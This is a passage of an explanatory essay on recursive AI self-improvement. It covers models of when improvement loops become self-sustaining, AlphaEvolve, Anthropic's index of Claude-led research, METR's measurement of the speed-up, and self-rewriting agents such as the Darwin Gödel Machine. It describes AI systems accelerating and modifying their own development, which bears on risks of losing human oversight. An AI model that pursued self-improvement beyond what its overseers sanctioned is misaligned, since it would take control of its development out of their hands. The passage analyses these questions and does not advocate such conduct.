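*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the loop can also run between laboratories, so that several together pass the threshold when none of them does alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories causes 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's own factor is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1, but the combined factor is 1.1.

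### How far an improvement spreads

DragonGod's post on the compact and ensemble hypotheses argues that the returns on improving a mind depend on how far the improvements transfer. If one algorithm does everything, as the compact hypothesis holds, a better algorithm is also better at AI research. But if abilities are largely separate, as the ensemble hypothesis holds, a system can become much better at chess or chemistry without becoming a better AI researcher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that better performance on general tasks may not help with the activities that hold research back.

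The basic model can include the fraction *t* of each improvement that transfers to research ability. If one unit of research ability leads to 1.2 units of improvement in the next system, then *r* is 1.2*t*. If half of the improvement transfers, *r* is 0.6 and the total is 2.5. If 90% transfers, *r* is 1.08 and the total has no limit.

Broad transfer can therefore strengthen the loop, but the loop can also be strong without broadening the system's abilities. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. If *r* is 0.9 for research ability, and each unit of research ability adds 0.05 units to everything else, an initial research gain of one unit grows to 10 units but adds only 0.5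 units elsewhere.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly where computers can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics. Other abilities might depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Progress could still spread to those abilities, for example if a narrow research system found a way for models to learn new subjects from very few examples. The convergence argument requires a discovery of that sort, because in its last step the process must move towards generality as well as speed up.

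### AlphaEvolve's closed loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a small example of such a loop. It uses the company's Gemini language models to improve programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic test. The models propose changes, the test scores the resulting programs, and the best ones are added to a pool that the models build on in later rounds.

One of these programs was a matrix multiplication routine that Google uses to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method.

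Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, but Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each round of improvement takes months. The method works in many subjects, but only on problems whose solutions can be tested automatically, and people still chose the problems. A faster training routine also makes the next model cheaper to produce without making it more general.

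### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the automated researchers' abilities.

In the simplest version of their condition, the loop is strong enough if

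$$\text{return to research} \times \text{extra research effort per unit of capability} \times \text{capability gained from better algorithms} > 1$$

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%. By the same estimate, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time adds less than a tenth of a point.

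The actual figure seems to be lower than 15%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. In the basic model, this makes *r* about 0.59, so every gain would eventually become about 2.4 times as large.

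Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. If the gain were twofold, *r* would be about 0.28. But the gain per point may also have changed recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The return to research is also uncertain. If research inputs had grown ninefold a year, the return would be 0.5, and the threshold would double to about 30%.

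The loop may also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training involves two equally long computations, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that one took no time, training would be only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots picking the low-hanging fruit in an orchard, to help measure what agents contribute when they make only the easiest improvements.

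Burtsev's model includes this kind of exhaustion. He divides the gain that returns through the loop by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If this ratio starts at 1.5 and the gain stays constant, the ratio falls in proportion to the distance left to the limit of current methods. It drops below 1 once research has covered a third of the original distance. A new research approach could extend the limit and start the process again. Burtsev also warns that rapid progress does not prove the loop is strong, because more money and computing power can speed up research without changing the ratio.

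Cunningham and Parker Whitfill don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. In a research note for METR (2026), they write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

### What the measurements at Anthropic cover

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

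Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models as raters. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries risks. The index measures shares of work rather than speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

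Spending figures are also a poor guide to research speed. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, but the chart doesn't show how much more research this spending produces.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the company's risk report from August, in which Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

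Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a more direct measurement that METR has since made. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and had access to results from unreleased models and to information about the company's training and computing capacity. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considers that share very uncertain. If the share is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, and AI multiplied it by about 1.6. This is compatible with Anthropic's judgement in August.

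In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published before this study, warned that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 illustrates this.

The new study has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Even an exact doubling of the pace would not show that *r* has reached 1, because a loop with *r* at 0.5 also doubles the pace before it levels off. Telling these cases apart would require checking whether the pace kept rising while staff and computing power stayed constant. The tests also cover tasks that are easy to check, so the scores are better evidence of acceleration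 than of broadening.

### An algorithm that sets its own problems

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm", which would search automatically for all the components of intelligence. By his description, most AI researchers instead try to discover these components one by one and hope to combine them later. Clune's algorithm would design the networks' architectures, invent their learning methods and generate their training tasks. He takes evolution on Earth as proof that this kind of process can produce general intelligence, but accepts that the algorithm might need an enormous amount of computation.

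The task generator matters most to the convergence argument, because a solver stays general only while it keeps getting new kinds of problem. Clune, Rui Wang and colleagues built an early example called POET, also in 2019. It creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and pairs each course with a neural network that controls the walker. It alters the courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard, and regularly tests whether a network from one course does better on another than that course's own network.

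These exchanges solved courses that direct training could not. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. Its network moved to a course with tree stumps, where it had to learn to stand up, which training on flat ground would not have taught it. When it returned to the flat course, it outperformed the original.

POET nevertheless produced a growing set of specialist networks, one for each course, rather than one general walker. It also ran short of new challenges because it could vary only a few types of obstacle. A 2020 version that could generate richer terrain kept producing new courses for longer, but all of them were still walking courses.

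The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to software. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its success rate on one set of real software faults rose from 20% to 50%. The loop works because editing its own code is a programming task, so getting better at the test also makes the agent better at changing itself. But the language model inside the agent stayed the same, people chose the problems, and the setup rewarded only programming ability.
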